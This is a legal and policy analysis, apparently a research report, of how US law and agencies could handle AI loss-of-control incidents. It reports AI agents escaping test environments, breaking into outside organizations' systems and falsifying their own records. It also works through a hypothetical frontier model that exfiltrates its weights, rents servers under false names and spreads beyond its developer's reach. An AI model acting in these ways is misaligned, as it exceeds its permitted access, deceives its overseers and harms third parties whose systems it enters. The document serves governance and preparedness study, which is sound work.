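The June export order against Anthropic is the boldest use of existing authority so far. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called its legal basis plausible, but Small Wars Journal's summary of that article, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), noted that it is unsettled whether using a model remotely counts as an export. No court decided the question. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. The order shows that the government can act within hours when a company complies. It is weaker evidence of what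 the government could do if a company fought the order or if the danger didn't involve foreign users.

The FTC probably has the best case for acting alone. It could argue that careless containment of AI agents is an unfair practice, much as it has argued about careless data security. In 2015, a federal appeals court let it use that theory against the hotel company Wyndham, after hackers stole guests' payment card details. But in 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to overhaul its data security, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to "contain AI agents adequately" could fail for the same reason, since no federal standard defines adequate containment. The FTC could set a standard by rule, but its procedure for such rules is slow, and the rule would probably face a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

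Demanding information would be much easier. The FTC could order the leading AI developers to describe every case in which an agent left its test environment, including cases they never made public. It usually sends such orders to fewer than ten companies, which avoids a lengthy review by the White House budget office, and there are few enough frontier developers to stay under that limit. But the answers would come slowly. The FTC took a year to publish its staff report on the AI partnerships it began studying in January 2024.

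The administration could encourage this without a new law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But the commission would decide whether to send the orders. Its statute does not require it to ask about loss of control, or to act if a developer reports that an agent has escaped.

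## Why do the harms of autonomous AI fit poorly with existing law?

Most US regulatory and criminal statutes are written for cases where a person did something, usually on purpose, and officials can find that person. Many are also written for cases involving a finished product with a known use, or an identifiable injury. A case where an AI agent acts outside its instructions can lack all of these features, which is one reason agencies with strong powers over companies can do so little about loss of control.

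### The assumptions behind the statutes

Criminal law usually requires a human with a guilty state of mind. The federal conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. 371, punishes two or more persons who agree to commit a crime. According to Just Security, prosecutors must show that a defendant knowingly joined the agreement and intended the crime. If 700 people had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, conspiracy would have been an obvious charge. But the attackers were AI agents, which are not persons under the statute, and OpenAI could not have knowingly joined a plan it had not noticed.

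Safety regulation often begins when a company sells or releases something. Under 49 U.S.C. 30112, a carmaker may not sell a car that does not meet federal safety standards, but established carmakers may test such cars if they agree not to sell them afterwards. A similar rule for AI would exempt some of the most dangerous models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the models that developers use internally to usually be more capable than the public ones.

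Other statutes depend on what a product is for. Under 21 U.S.C. 321, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so the Food and Drug Administration can review an AI system that reads X-rays. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. If a coding agent broke into a hospital's network to use its computers, the maker's intended use would still be coding. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe the same problem in communications law, where the Federal Communications Commission might have authority over AI in telecommunications but not in health care or finance.

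Many laws apply only when someone has suffered an injury or probably will. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of incident that AI developers must report, and Arnold and Llerena found that three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Determining whether it does may require the very investigation that the report is meant to start.

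Injuries from AI agents can also be hard to trace, or even to notice. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not detected the break-ins. A victim that does not know about a break-in cannot report it or sue.

Finally, courts rely on people to obey their orders. Under 18 U.S.C. 401, a federal court can fine or jail someone who disobeys a lawful order, but an AI agent has no money or freedom to lose. The court would have to order the developer to stop the agent, which works only if the developer can. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders.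 Authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace those officeholders, but an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person behind it.

### A break-in under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Suppose a developer tells an AI agent to attack a simulated company network. Without being told to, the agent finds a flaw in its test environment, reaches the internet and uses a stolen password to enter a real company's server, where it copies private files and alters some records to hide what it did.

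The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded that the reported actions of OpenAI's agents would probably fall under the Act if a human had taken them. Four offenses in the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030* come close to fitting the example.

| Provision | Conduct | Required state of mind |
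|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Intent to access |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that cause damage | Knowledge of sending them, and intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage | Intent to access, and recklessness about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage and loss | Intent to access |

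Some elements are easy to prove. The Act protects any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes almost any company server. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, so altering the records would count, though copying files might not.

It is harder to say who accessed the server. The Act punishes "whoever" does so, and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how that word applies to AI in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon objected to Perplexity's web browser, whose AI assistant could shop on Amazon's site for users. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The court concluded that the users had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity had not. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or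 Intruder* (2026), the decisive fact was that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reported.

No user asked an escaped agent to visit the victim's server, and the agent's commands may come directly from the developer's computers. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the developer, which does count as a person because it is a corporation, accessed the server. The Ninth Circuit left that question open.

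The agent in the example clearly lacked authorization, because it used a stolen password. The precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit held that graduate student Robert Morris had acted without authorization because his self-copying program exploited software flaws and guessed passwords. The program had spread across the internet in 1988 and crashed many computers.

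But an agent can do harm without breaking in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not violate the Act by using their access for an improper purpose. As Ropes & Gray also notes, the Ninth Circuit has held that collecting publicly available data is not unauthorized access. If an agent misused a cloud account that its developer had let it use, the developer might have lost control of the agent without any unauthorized access.

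Intent is the biggest obstacle. Three of the four offenses require someone to access the computer intentionally, and the fourth requires intent to cause damage. The developer's staff meant the agent to attack only the simulation. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, a judge in the Amazon case asked at oral argument, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Even if a court decided that an agent can have intent, this one might not have known that its target was real. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so they could have mistaken the three organizations' systems for part of the test.

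### Could recklessness or negligence fill the gap?

Cohen and colleagues argue that a developer could be liable for recklessness under section (a)(5)(B) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it disabled a capable model's safeguards while leaving a connection to outside networks. There may be good evidence that a developer knew of the risk. For example, the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behavior.

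The text of the Act is a serious problem for this theory, because recklessness applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that someone accessed the computer intentionally. In *Morris*, the Second Circuit held that the government did not have to prove intent to cause harm, but Morris had designed his program to enter computers where he had no account. His mistake was to underestimate how fast it would copy itself. The court also cited a 1986 Senate report, which explained that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

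Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim that a carmaker's remote software update had damaged a customer's vehicle. Porsche sent that update on purpose, whereas a developer that tried to contain its agent did not mean it to enter anyone else's computer.

The case would be stronger if staff had seen agents break into outside computers and continued the test anyway. A jury might then infer that the staff intended the next break-in, or at least knew it was practically certain. A conviction seems unlikely after a single unexpected escape. Trump's June 2 order told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers illegally, but a president cannot remove the requirement to prove intent.

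Negligence is not enough for liability under the Act either. Victims can sue for damages, but they must prove a violation, including intent. The Act also bars suits over "the negligent design or manufacture" of software. Congress could create a new offense of recklessly or negligently losing control of a dangerous system, and Mishcon de Reya raises a similar possibility for British law.

For now, a victim would probably have to bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the victim would need to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. More incidents would make such harm easier to foresee, and Meta has also said that one of its models hacked another company during testing. A California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI system, but they can still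 argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility. Someone also has to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he does not plan to.

### Judging the people behind the agent

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that courts should get around the problem of intent by no longer looking for a state of mind in AI systems. Courts could instead presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also ask whether the people who designed, trained, hosted or used the program took reasonable care, whatever those people intended.

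Ayres and Balkin argue that intent requirements protect human freedom, which an AI program does not have. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker understood that the words were threatening, partly so that people would not be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin add that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human worker with an AI agent.

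This would make the break-in much easier to judge. A court would examine how the developer built the test environment, who was watching it and how staff responded to earlier warnings. But someone would have to define reasonable containment, and a court would have few frontier developers to compare. The approach is also weakest for behavior that no one foresaw, which may include the most dangerous kinds.

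Ayres and Balkin would use a standard of reasonableness even where a statute requires knowledge or purpose. That standard would be difficult to apply to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, without new legislation, because it would punish the careless access that Congress chose to exclude, and courts usually resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

### Designing AI systems to follow the law

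*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties on AI agents themselves. It calls such an agent a "legal actor", which has legal duties but need not have rights. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. The article compares such an agent to a knife that could sense that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so.

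The proposal fixes a technical problem with holding developers liable for their agents. An employer is automatically liable for an employee's wrongdoing only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent with no legal duties cannot commit a legal wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its written reasoning and scientific study of its inner workings. They also suggest defining some violations by the act alone, so that entering the server without permission would be a violation regardless of the agent's intent.

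Ayres and Balkin reject the idea that AI programs are the responsible actors. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that giving AI agents duties does not excuse developers, who would be responsible for making the agents comply. A person or company would pay under either view, so the disagreement matters more for design than for compensation.

Law-following design is more useful for prevention, since it could stop an agent before it breaks in. O'Keefe and colleagues would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in high-stakes settings, especially government. But they accept that AI agents will not follow the law by default, and a misaligned agent might ignore this part of its design too. Cybersecurity tests are also difficult because the developer wants the agent to attack a simulated company, so the agent must be able to tell it from a real one.

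Evidence from the agent could also be unreliable. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating innocent-looking reasoning as proof of innocence, and Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records.

### Making developers pay regardless of fault

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its AI system caused even if the developer had been careful. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025, which O'Keefe and colleagues describe, proposed this for certain harms to third parties. It would apply if the model did something that would be a crime or a tort (a civil wrong) if a sane adult did it. The victim of the break-in would not need to prove what the developer's staff were thinking or which precaution they had missed, which would be hard to do because most of the evidence would be inside the company.

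Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether developers should be strictly liable or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. A 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance, which Ayres and Balkin cite, offered a compromise in which a company would be strictly liable unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Someone would still have to decide what is reasonable, but the company would have the stronger reason to produce the evidence.

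Strict liability does not settle who should pay when one company builds a model, another customizes it and a third hosts it. It also gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about a break-in that the victim has not noticed. The largest harms could also cost more than the responsible company can pay. Congress requires nuclear power plants to carry insurance against accidents, but the damage from a severe loss of control could exceed the coverage of any realistic policy.

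### Corporations, animals and dangerous activities

Courts already deal with many harms without asking whether the thing that caused them had intentions. A corporation has no mind, yet since 1909 the Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to attribute employees' intentions to their company. The owner of a tiger must usually pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was locked. In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir owner was held liable when its water flooded a neighbor's mine, although he had not been careless himself. Most American states have a similar rule for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

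These examples show that courts and legislatures could compensate victims of AI agents without deciding whether a machine has a mind. The comparison with animals is especially good because many states hold a dog's owner strictly liable once the owner knows the dog is dangerous, and after the incidents of 2026 every frontier developer knows that an agent may leave its test environment.

The comparison with corporations is weaker because it normally depends on a court attributing an employee's intent to the company. If an AI escapes unexpectedly, there may be no employee who intended the harm. Strict liability for dangerous activities also usually covers physical injury and property damage, so it might not help a company that lost only secrets and staff time.

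Criminal law doesn't always require intent either. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. Congress could write a similar law for AI developers.

All this helps a lot with compensation but much less with prevention. The threat of a lawsuit does encourage care, and Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and containment measures before reducing safety controls. But a developer pays only if a victim notices the harm, traces it, sues and wins. Compensation would also be of little use after an irreversible loss of control.

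Sharma and Rozenshtein explain that a private plaintiff must show a concrete injury, while an agency can act on a risk. For this reason, governments do not rely on lawsuits alone for other dangers. They license explosives dealers and inspect dams before anyone is hurt. When OpenAI's agents took over one of its internal services in early July, the company was the only apparent victim, so no outsider had grounds to sue over it.

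## Who would respond if an AI system copied itself beyond its developer's reach?

Suppose a frontier model copies its weights out of its developer's network. A week later, copies are running on computers in six states and two foreign countries. The model rented some of these computers from cloud companies under false names and broke into the others. The developer cannot stop the copies because it controls none of the computers.

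No developer has publicly reported such a case. If one happened, the federal government would probably treat it as a cyberattack, because it has a plan for cyberattacks and no public plan for escaped AI. The cyberattack plan is better suited to helping victims than to finding and stopping every copy.

### The federal plan for cyberattacks

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, sets the basic division of work. The FBI leads "threat response": investigating the attack, working out who is behind it and disrupting it. Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads "asset response": giving victims technical help and warning others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. An attacked private company normally manages its own business recovery.

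The agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety. Any two agencies that regularly take part in the White House's cyber policy group can request a coordination group. But the directive does not change any agency's legal authority, so if neither the FBI nor CISA can order a company to shut down a server, a joint group cannot either.

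PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the security of computers or data. The definition does not require a human attacker, so a copy that broke into a hospital's server would qualify. A copy that ran on a rented server without attacking other computers might not, even if it were more dangerous. The directive also does not provide for dealing with the company that built the attacking software, since the makers of malicious software are usually criminals or spies.

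The more detailed National Cyber Incident Response Plan also dates from 2016. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft replacement, and Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still described it as a draft in late November 2026. The draft's procedures apply from level two on a severity scale of zero to five, and level three counts as significant. Compliance is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. The plan covers only the cyber part of an emergency, so if an attack cut off a city's water, officials would handle the shortage under a separate disaster plan.

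### Detection

The developer is most likely to notice the copying first, because it can watch for unusual transfers out of its own network. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. This is a weak safeguard, given that OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face.

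If the developer missed the escape, a cloud company might notice a suspicious account, or a victim might find strange software on its servers. CISA or the NSA might also come across a copy. But no agency is responsible for searching private American networks for escaped models. Officials would generally need the owner's consent or a court order to look inside a private computer.

Even a company that found a copy might not know how to classify it. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

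### Notification

The developer should call the FBI and CISA immediately, but no federal law clearly requires it to. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will eventually require some companies to report attacks on their systems. The planned rule would give them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA.

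The rule might cover some victims in the scenario, such as a power company. A large AI developer might also have to report, since its own model taking the weights could count as an incident. But that depends on who counts as a covered company, and the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text was not public. The 72-hour reporting deadline is also far longer than OpenAI's agents needed to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face.

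Companies can also share warnings voluntarily. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, but the protection depends on Congress renewing it. Geller (2026) reported in November that infrastructure companies' trade associations wanted a ten-year renewal (*AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

Under PPD-41, the first federal agency to learn of an incident must quickly tell the other relevant agencies. The directive predates CAISI, the government's main AI testing center, so it does not name CAISI as one of them. Officials could invite CAISI to help, but they would have to think of doing so during the emergency. In August 2026, Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings.

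### Attribution

The FBI would lead the effort to find out where the copies came from, including whose model it was and whether a person had released it. The bureau could run a normal criminal investigation if a thief had stolen the weights and launched the copies, but it might have no suspect if the model had copied itself without human help.

Finding the answer could take a while, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. Even if the FBI had the developer's records, it would need the developer's engineers to help interpret them. If the model's weights were freely available online, thousands of people might have had a copy.

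Intelligence agencies would look for evidence that a foreign government was involved. PPD-41 gives the lead on this work to the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but in August 2025 the office announced plans to fold the center's work into other units. On November 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the intelligence director, would also run the White House cyber office temporarily. He also leads the president's Super Intelligence Force. Having one person in all three jobs could speed up decisions, but the arrangement is due to end when the Senate confirms a national cyber director.

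### Containment

The rented computers would be the easiest to deal with. A cloud company can close an account that breaks its terms of service, and most would probably do so if the FBI asked. But closing one account might prompt the other copies to move, so officials would want every company to act at about the same time, and nobody has clear authority to set that time. If a company refused, agents would need a warrant, which requires evidence of a crime.

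The compromised computers belong to victims, who may not know that they hold a copy. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure provides a way to remove the copy remotely. Before December 2016, a judge could usually authorize a search only within the judge's own district. Now a single judge can approve remote access to computers in many districts if someone has used technology to hide the computers' locations. A judge can also approve it in an investigation of computer damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

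The FBI used this kind of warrant in August 2023 against Qakbot, malicious software that had joined infected computers into a botnet, which criminals controlled remotely. According to the Justice Department, the FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Agents redirected the botnet's traffic to FBI servers and used them to make the infected computers download a program that uninstalled Qakbot.

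The operation is good evidence that the FBI can clean a huge number of private computers remotely. But it worked because the infected computers took instructions from the criminals' servers, which the FBI could imitate. Copies of an AI system might act independently, leaving no central channel to take over. Microsoft also reported a new Qakbot campaign that December, so the cleanup did not end the threat permanently. On the other hand, a frontier model needs far more computing power than Qakbot did, so there would be fewer places to search for its copies.

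The Act's intent requirement could also make the warrant harder to get, because a judge must find probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime. Agents could probably get a warrant while they still suspected a human hacker, but it would be harder once the evidence suggested that a model had escaped without anyone intending it. Congress could fix this by allowing courts to approve the removal of a dangerous AI system even if no one had committed a crime.

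Rule 41 does not authorize searches of computers in other countries, so the FBI would ask foreign police for help with those. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, gives its members a 24-hour contact network, but neither China nor Russia has joined. The president could also order US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to disrupt foreign servers. A host country that had not agreed might see that as an attack.

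A 2026 presidential memorandum aims to recruit private contractors for cyber operations abroad. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey doubts that large companies will accept the poorly defined legal risks. Because the memorandum concerns foreign criminal networks, it also may not cover an escaped American model.

### Recovery

CISA would help victims repair their systems if they asked, and would warn others about the weaknesses the copies had used. But it might struggle to help many companies at once. *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the administration had cut about 1,000 employees from CISA, which had not had a Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. CISA may be recovering, since *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September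 that the agency was close to a large round of hiring.

Someone would also have to decide when the emergency was over. Each victim of an ordinary attack can decide that for its own network, but one surviving copy of an AI system could start the problem again. Someone would therefore have to keep searching for copies after the victims had recovered, and no agency has a statutory duty to do that.

No standing body is required to investigate what went wrong, either. The Cyber Safety Review Board used to examine major cyber incidents, but Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends creating a way to review AI incidents and learn from them.

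### Could the president use emergency powers?

If voluntary help and court warrants were too slow, the president could turn to emergency laws. Four are the most likely candidates, though Congress wrote none of them with escaped AI in mind.

| Law | What must happen first | What the president could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | A governor usually asks for help, and the president declares an emergency or major disaster | Send federal money, supplies and staff |
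| Defense Production Act | The president decides that an order would promote the national defense | Make companies put government orders first, allocate materials and services, and demand information |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Investigate and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest |
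| Section 706 of the Communications Act | The president proclaims a war or threat of war or, for radio only, another national emergency | Close communications facilities or take control of them |

The Stafford Act would help fund recovery, but it does not authorize officials to shut down a private company's computers. Its definition of a "major disaster" covers natural catastrophes and any fire, flood or explosion, so an attack that only damaged data would not qualify. The president could still declare an "emergency", a broader category that comes with less aid, and could do so without a governor's request if the federal government has primary responsibility for the problem, as President Trump did for Covid-19 in March 2020.

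Under the Defense Production Act, the president could require a security company to work on the government's case before its other customers'. The president could also order a cloud company to supply clean computers for a hospital whose systems were infected. The Act protects companies from damages claims when they break other contracts to obey such an order, which would be valuable in the first few days.

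The Defense Production Act is less suitable for containment, because its main purpose is to get companies to supply goods and services. A government lawyer could argue that the power to allocate services includes the power to deny computing services to an escaped model. A court might find that interpretation too creative, especially after the Supreme Court's recent decisions on agency power. Most of the Act's powers are also temporary and lapse unless Congress renews them.

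The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American economic sanctions, to freeze the property of a foreign hosting company that refused to remove a copy. But the law requires a threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States, and this model came from an American laboratory. The president would have to argue that the copies abroad had become a separate foreign threat. Even then, the president could freeze only property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. That would probably exclude an American-owned server in Ohio that the AI system had rented with stolen American credit cards.

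The courts may also be unwilling to read IEEPA broadly. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs.

Section 706 comes closest to an off switch for the internet. It lets the president close or take over facilities for "wire communication", which probably include the cables that carry most internet traffic. But the president can use this power over wire facilities only during a war or a threat of war. An escaped AI system with no government behind it is unlikely to meet that test. The president could invoke the section more easily if officials mistakenly blamed China.

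Using section 706 could also make the emergency worse. Cutting internet cables would slow the spread of new copies, but the existing ones would keep running on any computer that still had electricity. Hospitals and banks would lose their connections, and so would many of the people trying to remove the copies.

A president could use several of these laws together, and companies might comply without challenging them in court, as Anthropic did with the June export controls. But none of the four laws clearly authorizes an order to shut down an American company's computers because an American AI system has escaped onto them. As of early December 2026, legislation to give Homeland Security that power had only been proposed.

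### What happened when officials rehearsed it

RAND has run exercises on a more extreme version of this emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's top national security advisers. Seven were current or former senior government officials, ten were government staff, and the rest were analysts.

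In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

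Participants disagreed about how to respond mainly because they disagreed about who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not easily deter China and seek its help at the same time. All four groups thought it would help to set up a private channel to China before such a crisis.

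Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. But participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to shut down only the dangerous ones. They thought the government was poorly equipped to do this and would need the companies that build and run the systems. All four groups also wanted a way to attack the rogue agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

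Participants in one session realized they might not be able to trust their phones or email, because the agents could have compromised the networks. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed.

Many participants concluded that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This conclusion calls for some caution because the designers had decided in advance that the agents would be everywhere by the second half of the exercises. The exercises also did not test whether the proposed actions were legal. The more useful result is that experienced officials kept asking for things the government could prepare now, including a detailed response plan, quick analysis of unfamiliar AI models and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

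### Preparing before an emergency

Researchers had raised the problem before these exercises. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. They also wanted developers to prepare rapid containment measures, since containment may fail once a system has gained control of significant resources.

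Some of this needs no new law. Egan and colleagues recommend that AI companies help CISA update its incident response playbooks and that the government hold regular exercises with companies and nonprofits. A president could order agencies to begin both right away. Naming CAISI as a participant in the cyber response plan would be another simple improvement, since responders would not have to look for AI experts during an attack.

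According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the version of China's national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This gives Chinese officials a reason to plan for an escaped model, though it does not prove that they could contain one.

The right preparation also depends on whether containment is still possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. To prepare for the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack. The private owners of power grids, hospitals and banks would have to do much of that work.

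## How have presidents divided the duties since 2023?

Two presidential directives have required checks of private AI models for signs of loss of control, and neither is still in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report some of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. His 2024 national security memorandum directed the department's AI testing center to examine whether models could act maliciously on their own. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and the memorandum in June 2026. His own directives deal mainly with hacking and with AI systems the government uses.

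### Biden's reporting rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its strictest rules covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of dangerous abilities were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

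Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative" in the Center for a New American Security's annotated copy of the order (CNAS, 2023). He added that the best models of the time already showed early signs of such abilities. Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company and falsified some of their own records.

Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests. These tests are organized searches for weaknesses in a system, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any testing for self-replication.

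The rule applied while a company was developing a model, whether or not the company planned to release it. It could have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI had used enough computing power to train it. The order's initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than almost any model had needed by 2023. But a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report on it. The rule also did not require companies to report an escape, and no official had to act on a worrying result.

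Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used older laws. The reporting rule was based on the Defense Production Act, and critics objected that Congress had passed that law to secure military supplies, not to supervise software companies. A separate rule would have required cloud companies to keep records on foreign customers. In his notice to Congress (*House Document 118-75*), Biden tied that rule to an existing national emergency over cyberattacks.

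In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required developers to report quarterly, but it never finalized the regulation. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, ending the legal duty to report tests for self-replication.

### The 2024 memorandum on testing

Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, known as NSM-25, came closest to making loss of control an agency's job. It assigned the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release. The text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) lists "system autonomy" among the risks to assess, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

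The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. The quoted phrase covers both an agent that breaks into a company without instructions and one that carries out a criminal's plan with little supervision, so an evaluator could have satisfied the memorandum by testing only for misuse.

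NSM-25 also required other agencies to send the institute their own test results within 30 days. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend fixes. The institute would also report to the president at least once a year on its findings and on whether its testing methods were good enough.

Other agencies had narrower testing jobs. The NSA was to run classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to test them for nuclear and radiological risks. Eight departments and agencies, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, were to prioritize research on AI safety.

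All the institute's work depended on companies' cooperation, and the main testing deadline applied to models due for public release. The memorandum also required guidance for developers, but the listed topics included weapons, cyberattacks, harassment and impersonation, not autonomy. The memorandum did not make anyone responsible for responding if a model escaped.

### Trump's AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered a new plan for AI. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), assigned the plan to three White House advisers, who covered science, national security, and AI and cryptocurrency. They had 180 days to write it with help from other officials.

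*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as national security risks that agencies should test for. It does not list loss of control. CAISI would lead the evaluations, working with AI developers and with agencies that have relevant expertise.

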